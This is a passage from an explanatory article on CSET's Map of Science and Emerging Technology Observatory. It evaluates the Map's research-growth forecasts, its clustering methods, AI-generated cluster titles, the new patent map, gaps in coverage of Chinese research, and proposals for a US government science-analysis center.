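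For the forecasts, Rahkovsky and colleagues kept the four weights from 2020, although these came from Scopus data. They also replaced one indicator, the change in reference vitality, with "citation vitality", which measures how recently other papers have cited the cluster. They gave the new indicator the old one's weight of 0.100, which may not suit it. This was the smallest of the four weights, so the change probably made only a modest difference.

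Rahkovsky and colleagues tested the model on three past periods, starting in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and redrew the clusters nine times for each. The CSI averaged 0.17 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.19. This is well below the FUSE threshold and about what the simple peak rule would have scored on Scopus. They blamed sparser citation links between the four databases. Their software could match only about half of the non-Chinese references in the Chinese database, compared with about 75% of references in Web of Science. Missing links blur the edges of the clusters and make their growth harder to predict. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not report a test with newly fitted weights, so the old weights may also have contributed.

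For AI clusters (those with more than half of their papers on AI), the average was 0.19, but results ranged from 0.08 to 0.43. Rahkovsky and colleagues attributed this mainly to randomness in the clustering algorithm, which changed the set of AI clusters from run to run. A single run could therefore have made the method look much better or much worse than its average.

The actual forecast covered May 2020 to May 2023. The team ranked the 55,975 clusters with at least 20 papers in the previous year and selected the top 2,000, or 3.6%. These included 161 of 600 AI clusters, or 27%, among them interpretable machine learning, soft robotics, text completion and autonomous driving. A momentum model could be expected to favor AI in 2020, when so many of the field's papers were new.

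The team used these forecasts to compare research funders. Of the AI clusters that received above-median support from the US National Science Foundation, 35% were on the extreme growth list, compared with 22% for the European Commission. The forecasts had a CSI of 0.19, so the comparison is better evidence of which funders backed already popular research than of which ones backed research that would later grow quickly.

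CSET also used the forecasts in *Measuring AI RC Growth*, which counted 4,187 clusters forecast to have extreme growth and 50,076 that had already grown by at least 8% a year over the previous three years. The second count suggests that 8% growth is not very extreme when measured from any starting point rather than from the peak.

### What happened to the forecasts

Klavans and colleagues had also published ten AI forecasts for 2018, including generative adversarial networks, few-shot learning and hate speech detection, and said they looked forward to scoring them once they had data for 2021. No public score seems to exist for those ten forecasts or for the 161 AI clusters as a group.

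CSET has, however, reported in ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* that its 2021 model had an overall precision of only about 10%. Nine out of ten clusters it flagged did not see extreme growth in the next three years. Since the CSI can never be higher than precision, it must have been about 0.10 at most, below the 0.17 in the earlier tests. ETO also puts the share of all clusters with extreme growth at under 9%. The model was hardly better than picking clusters at random if the real share was close to 9%, and a bit more than twice as good if it was nearer the 4% in the Scopus data.

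It is unclear why the results got worse. The pandemic disrupted publishing during the first forecast period, and the rush into COVID research may have reduced other topics' share of publications. Rahkovsky and colleagues had also warned that a map redrawn only every three to five years might not reflect an area that grows rapidly within one to three years.

SciTech meanwhile kept working on better models for CSET. For the data set *Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"*, Boyack and Klavans (2022) computed 81 indicators for 20,747 clusters and looked at growth over three and four years from 2016. Later work on these clusters raised the accuracy score from 32.2 to 39.6 by smoothing the indicators over time and choosing the best two of 123 for each of 26 fields. Each field has 7,503 possible pairs, and some will score well by chance, so the improvement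 needs testing on later years.

CSET's analysts did not always use the forecasts. In *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, Probasco and Schoeberl (2024) wrote that "data alone cannot predict scientific revolutions". They selected clusters by recent growth and by how often other clusters cited them, then asked experts what the research might mean.

CSET has since replaced the 2021 model with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, including publication trends, the number of preprints and international collaboration. ETO reports "huge gains in predictive power" over a probit model, the type of regression behind the old formula. But users can no longer work out a score by hand and see why a cluster ranks high.

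The gains may also be smaller in practice. ETO trained the network on 80% of the clusters and tested it on the other 20%, but both groups covered the same forecast years, 2015 to 2022. Like Columbia's model in FUSE, the network could learn from results a real forecaster would not yet have had. A fairer test would train the network only on outcomes known by a certain date and score it on forecasts made after that date. The current forecasts use data up to the end of 2025 and cover 2026 to 2028, so nobody can fully score them before 2029.

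## How does CSET monitor emerging technology today, and what does it miss?

The growth forecast is only one of the filters on the Map of Science, and the Map is useful without it. According to the Map's user guide, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, Murdick conceived and started the project, and CSET released a prototype on 6 October 2021. A year later the Map became part of the Observatory, which now offers eight free tools, including a collection of AI laws and a guide to the supply chain for advanced chips.

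On a computer, the Map shows more than 91,000 dots, one for each research cluster. A dot's color shows the cluster's main discipline, and its size reflects the number of papers from the last five years. Clusters are close together if their papers often cite each other or have similar titles and abstracts. Users can start without a search term, but they need some idea of which filters to apply.

### A search, step by step

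In ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity*, analysts looked for the most active research on both subjects. They found 84 clusters that the Map counts as relevant to both. A cluster is relevant to AI if at least 10% of its papers from the last five years are about AI, and the same rule applies to cybersecurity, so some of the 84 may be mostly about something else. The analysts then kept the eight clusters that had at least 1,000 papers from the last five years and a growth rating of 90 or higher, which means they grew faster over the past three years than at least 90% of the others.

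The fastest-growing was cluster 28702, "Security and Safety of Language Models", with a rating of 99.97, which means only about 27 clusters on the whole Map can have grown faster. Clicking on a cluster opens a page with a short summary, its key papers, the institutions that publish most in it and the pairs of countries whose researchers work together. The page also shows how many patents from the last ten years cite the cluster's papers and how it compares with other clusters. A high number of patents suggests that companies are using the research, but a low number means little for a cluster this young because patents take years to appear.

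Finally, the analysts kept only clusters in which at least 10% of papers had an author at a Chinese organization. Three of the eight remained, and two dealt with federated learning, a way to train a shared model without pooling everyone's data. ETO took this as a sign of significant Chinese involvement. A 10% threshold supports that reading, but it can't show that China leads the field.

The search took a few clicks, but its finding that research on the security of language models is growing wouldn't surprise anyone who follows AI. Similarly, in ETO's *Hot topics in AI and bioinformatics*, analysts narrowed 1,449 bioinformatics clusters to 110 that were at least 20% about AI, and then to 14 by size and growth. The most cited papers in those 14 were related to AlphaFold, the already famous AI system for predicting protein structures. Filters for size and growth favor well-known topics, so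 an analyst looking for something unfamiliar would have to accept smaller clusters and read through many more of them.

### New clusters since December 2025

Until December 2025, CSET grouped papers by citations alone. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* concedes that this sometimes put papers with "wildly different themes" together just because one cited another. CSET now uses text as well. A multilingual language model converts each title and abstract into numbers so that software can measure how similar two papers are. CSET combines the links between similar papers with the citation links, then divides the resulting network into clusters with the Leiden algorithm, which it also used in 2021.

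The algorithm is partly random, which is why the 2021 results for AI clusters varied so much. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the Research Cluster Dataset, the team therefore ran it five times and kept a citation link only if the two papers landed in the same cluster in at least three runs. This should make the clusters more stable. ETO also describes the new clusters as more coherent, which is plausible, but it has not published a comparison with the old ones.

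People use CSET's research clusters to look for new research, but CSET draws the clusters without the newest papers. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the Research and Patent Clusters Dataset, CSET first sets aside all papers less than 1,000 days old, along with older papers that have too few citation links. After drawing the clusters, it adds each of these papers to the one with which it has the strongest connection. CSET last redrew the clusters in December 2025, so no paper published after about March 2023 can have influenced their boundaries. Most of the research that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had to fit into clusters drawn from earlier work. A new topic can still show up as a burst of growth in an older cluster, but it won't get its own cluster until its papers are old enough and CSET redraws the clusters.

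The new clusters also don't correspond one-to-one to the old ones, so cluster numbers in earlier studies are obsolete, and a user can't look up on the current Map how a cluster from the 2021 forecast turned out. In mid-2026 the Map's user guide still described the 2021 formula, which ETO has since replaced with the neural network. ETO has not said whether the formula's poor results came from the old clusters or the new ones. ETO gives "Vision Language Models for Robotic Control" and "Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Space Exploration" as examples of clusters that the new model predicts will grow. Both were already in the 99th percentile for recent growth, so they don't show that the model can find a topic before it starts growing quickly.

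### Titles, open data and patents

Before April 2026, clusters had only a number and a list of keywords. In ETO's *New update to the Map of Science*, the team admitted that working out a cluster's theme from these could take some effort. Each cluster now has a title and a one-sentence summary by Gemini, Google's language model. Gemini receives the cluster's main fields, its keywords and the titles of its ten most central papers. A second prompt then rewords the summary to keep it neutral and short.

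ETO warns that some summaries may contain invented details, although staff check a sample. A bigger risk may be that a title drawn from ten of a cluster's papers makes the cluster seem to cover one subject when it covers several. The old keywords were harder to read, but they sometimes made it obvious that a cluster was mixed.

In July 2026 CSET also made its cluster data public, which it could not do earlier because the data included licensed material from commercial providers. The Merged Academic Corpus, CSET's combined collection of publication records, now has more than 280 million publications from the Lens, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and arXiv. In 2024 it also drew on Web of Science, a commercial database, and dropping that source probably made the release possible. The public files list each cluster's top papers, authors and institutions, but their documented fields don't include growth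 ratings or forecasts. An outsider who wants to score the current forecasts would have to export them from the Map now and keep them until 2029.

ETO also removed the Map's data on research funders in December 2025, so users can no longer compare funders as the 2021 paper did. This may not matter much, because Probasco and Schoeberl had found funder data sparse and inconsistent.

On 28 July 2026, ETO launched the Map of Patents, which covers 107 patent authorities and groups patents into more than 116,000 clusters. Since companies often patent one invention in several countries, CSET first combines the documents for each invention into a "family", then groups the families by citations, text and the subject codes that patent examiners assign. ETO's *Chart the innovation landscape* reported that CSET researchers had already used the clusters to trace how research funding from the US National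 Institutes of Health leads to patents.

The patent map can show commercial work that researchers never describe in a journal, but it isn't a faster signal. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the Map of Patents, the growth rating counts only patent families with at least one granted patent, by the date of the first grant. Patent offices often take years to decide, so a rise in grants this year reflects inventions from some time ago. The share of inventions that companies try to protect in several countries is a more timely indicator. Filing abroad is expensive, so companies normally do it only for inventions they expect to be valuable.

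### Two studies from 2024

The filters for subjects such as cybersecurity depend on software that decides what each paper is about. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) describes how CSET built some of this software. The team classified papers individually because keyword lists go out of date and citation clusters don't match topics neatly. For cybersecurity, it trained a language model on papers from arXiv, where authors and editors label the subject. For research on large language models and on chips, it used Gemini to summarize each paper in one sentence and then classify the summary.

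The team checked the results against papers that people had labeled. The table's last column gives an estimate of the actual number of relevant papers, calculated by multiplying the number found by precision and dividing by recall.

| Topic | Papers found since 2010 | Precision | Recall | Estimated true number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 507,828 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 542,000 |
| Large language models | 58,764 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 52,000 |
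| Chip design and fabrication | 1,198,381 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 1,412,000 |

About one in five of the papers classified as cybersecurity were not about it, and the classifier missed a quarter of those that were. These errors nearly cancel out in the total, but may not within a single country or cluster. The perfect recall for language models shouldn't be taken too literally, since the random sample probably contained few papers about them. The classifiers covered only publications in English. They are good enough for tracking the growth of a topic CSET has already chosen, but they can't discover new topics.

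Probasco and Schoeberl wanted to help the US Department of Defense notice research it might have missed. They started with papers by the department and its affiliated organizations rather than with keywords, because keywords would favor what people already knew. These papers appeared in 34,387 of the Map's 85,643 clusters at the time. The clusters with the highest share of them covered predictable topics, such as recognizing targets in infrared images, so the two researchers looked instead for clusters in which a defense paper was central or highly cited and had also influenced work elsewhere. From these, they kept the clusters that other clusters cited most and in which at least half of the papers were about AI. They sent the remaining 17 to six experts on military AI a week before a workshop.

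The experts were largely unfamiliar with one of the clusters, on detecting forged images, and thought it could matter for disinformation and clandestine operations. They also noticed that eight of the clusters together could improve how drones and other robots navigate. They learned nothing from a cluster on deep neural networks because it was too general. The method was less useful to participants with the widest professional networks, which suggests that it helps most where an organization has few contacts. No comparison group of experts worked without the data, so it is hard to say how much the clusters added to what a good discussion would have produced anyway.

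The experts were also surprised to find no cluster on large language models, two years after ChatGPT. Probasco and Schoeberl attributed this partly to the delay between a discovery and the papers about it. That can't be the whole reason, because Aiken and colleagues found tens of thousands of papers on language models in the same corpus, in a study published the same month. The selection rules probably mattered more, since a cluster needed an influential defense paper to qualify. CSET also redrew the clusters only every two years.

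### What the Map misses

The Map leaves out papers that appear only in journals based in China. This is a serious gap for a center that studies competition with China, and it has grown since 2021, when CSET's forecasts included the Chinese National Knowledge Infrastructure. Probasco and Schoeberl blamed restrictions on the use of such databases. ETO advises caution about any conclusion on Chinese research. It also runs Scout, a tool for following Chinese-language writing on science and technology. Scout may alert a reader to a missing topic, but it can't correct the Map's counts.

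Each cluster is also a snapshot, so users can see how many papers it gained each year but not whether it split off from another field or absorbed one. ETO suggests combining filters and reading the papers to reconstruct this history by hand, which is realistic for one cluster but not for thousands.

Data for the last year or two are incomplete because publishers and databases take time to supply them. ETO's growth rating covers three years, so much of the period it measures is incomplete. The rating compares clusters with each other, so the delay does little harm if it affects all of them equally. But the rating would understate growth in fields whose papers reach the databases more slowly.

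The Map can't show research that nobody publishes, and ETO concedes that it can't tell how much of it exists. For example, if an AI company found a weakness in widely used cryptography and withheld the method, the Map wouldn't show it.

Human judgment can fill part of this gap. Foretell, CSET's crowd-forecasting pilot, asked many people to estimate how likely future events were. Forecasters can consider a company's hiring or a change in government policy long before either affects the number of papers. But they can only answer questions somebody thinks to ask, while a map may reveal a subject nobody had considered.

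### Murdick's case for a government center

Murdick has argued that the government should do this kind of monitoring itself. Around 2020 he, Chhabra, Hannas and a fourth author wrote a short proposal for Washington policymakers, *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*. They pointed out that the US share of the world's research and development had fallen from more than two-thirds in 1960 to less than a third. They also wrote that China had more than 60,000 people collecting and analyzing foreign science from open sources, and the United States had no equivalent. It isn't clear which jobs the 60,000 figure includes.

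The proposed center would be independent, like the National Science Foundation, and outside the intelligence community. Chhabra and colleagues argued that intelligence agencies had neglected open sources for decades in favor of secret ones. The law also makes it difficult for these agencies to share information with companies and universities or to compare foreign capabilities with American ones. The center would help decide where to invest in research, watch for unwanted technology transfers and support forecasting. A September 2020 CSET report on Chinese research into AI and the brain, by Hannas and others, also recommended open-source monitoring within the government.

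The new center might duplicate work that existing agencies could do if Congress told them to, but Chhabra and colleagues thought the defense and energy departments had also failed to build strong open-source capabilities. It is less clear how the center would overcome CSET's own limits. More money would pay for more analysts and translators but would not necessarily restore access to Chinese databases, and open sources would still reveal little about secret research.

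Murdick (2023) made a broader request in *Written Testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick*, his statement to the House science committee on 22 June 2023, where he urged Congress to monitor the effects of its own technology policies. His main example was export controls on chips. He argued that the government should find out whether they slow a rival down, and whether they also hurt American companies or encourage workarounds. He said the government did not yet have "this comprehensive capability", and mentioned a proposed Office of Global Competition Analysis as one way to build it. Congress does not seem to have created either that office or the earlier center.

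The same testimony shows why such assessments need regular updating. Murdick told the committee that deploying large language models did not appear to be a high priority for China, probably because the Communist Party worried about what the models might generate. Chinese companies have since released some of the strongest open language models.
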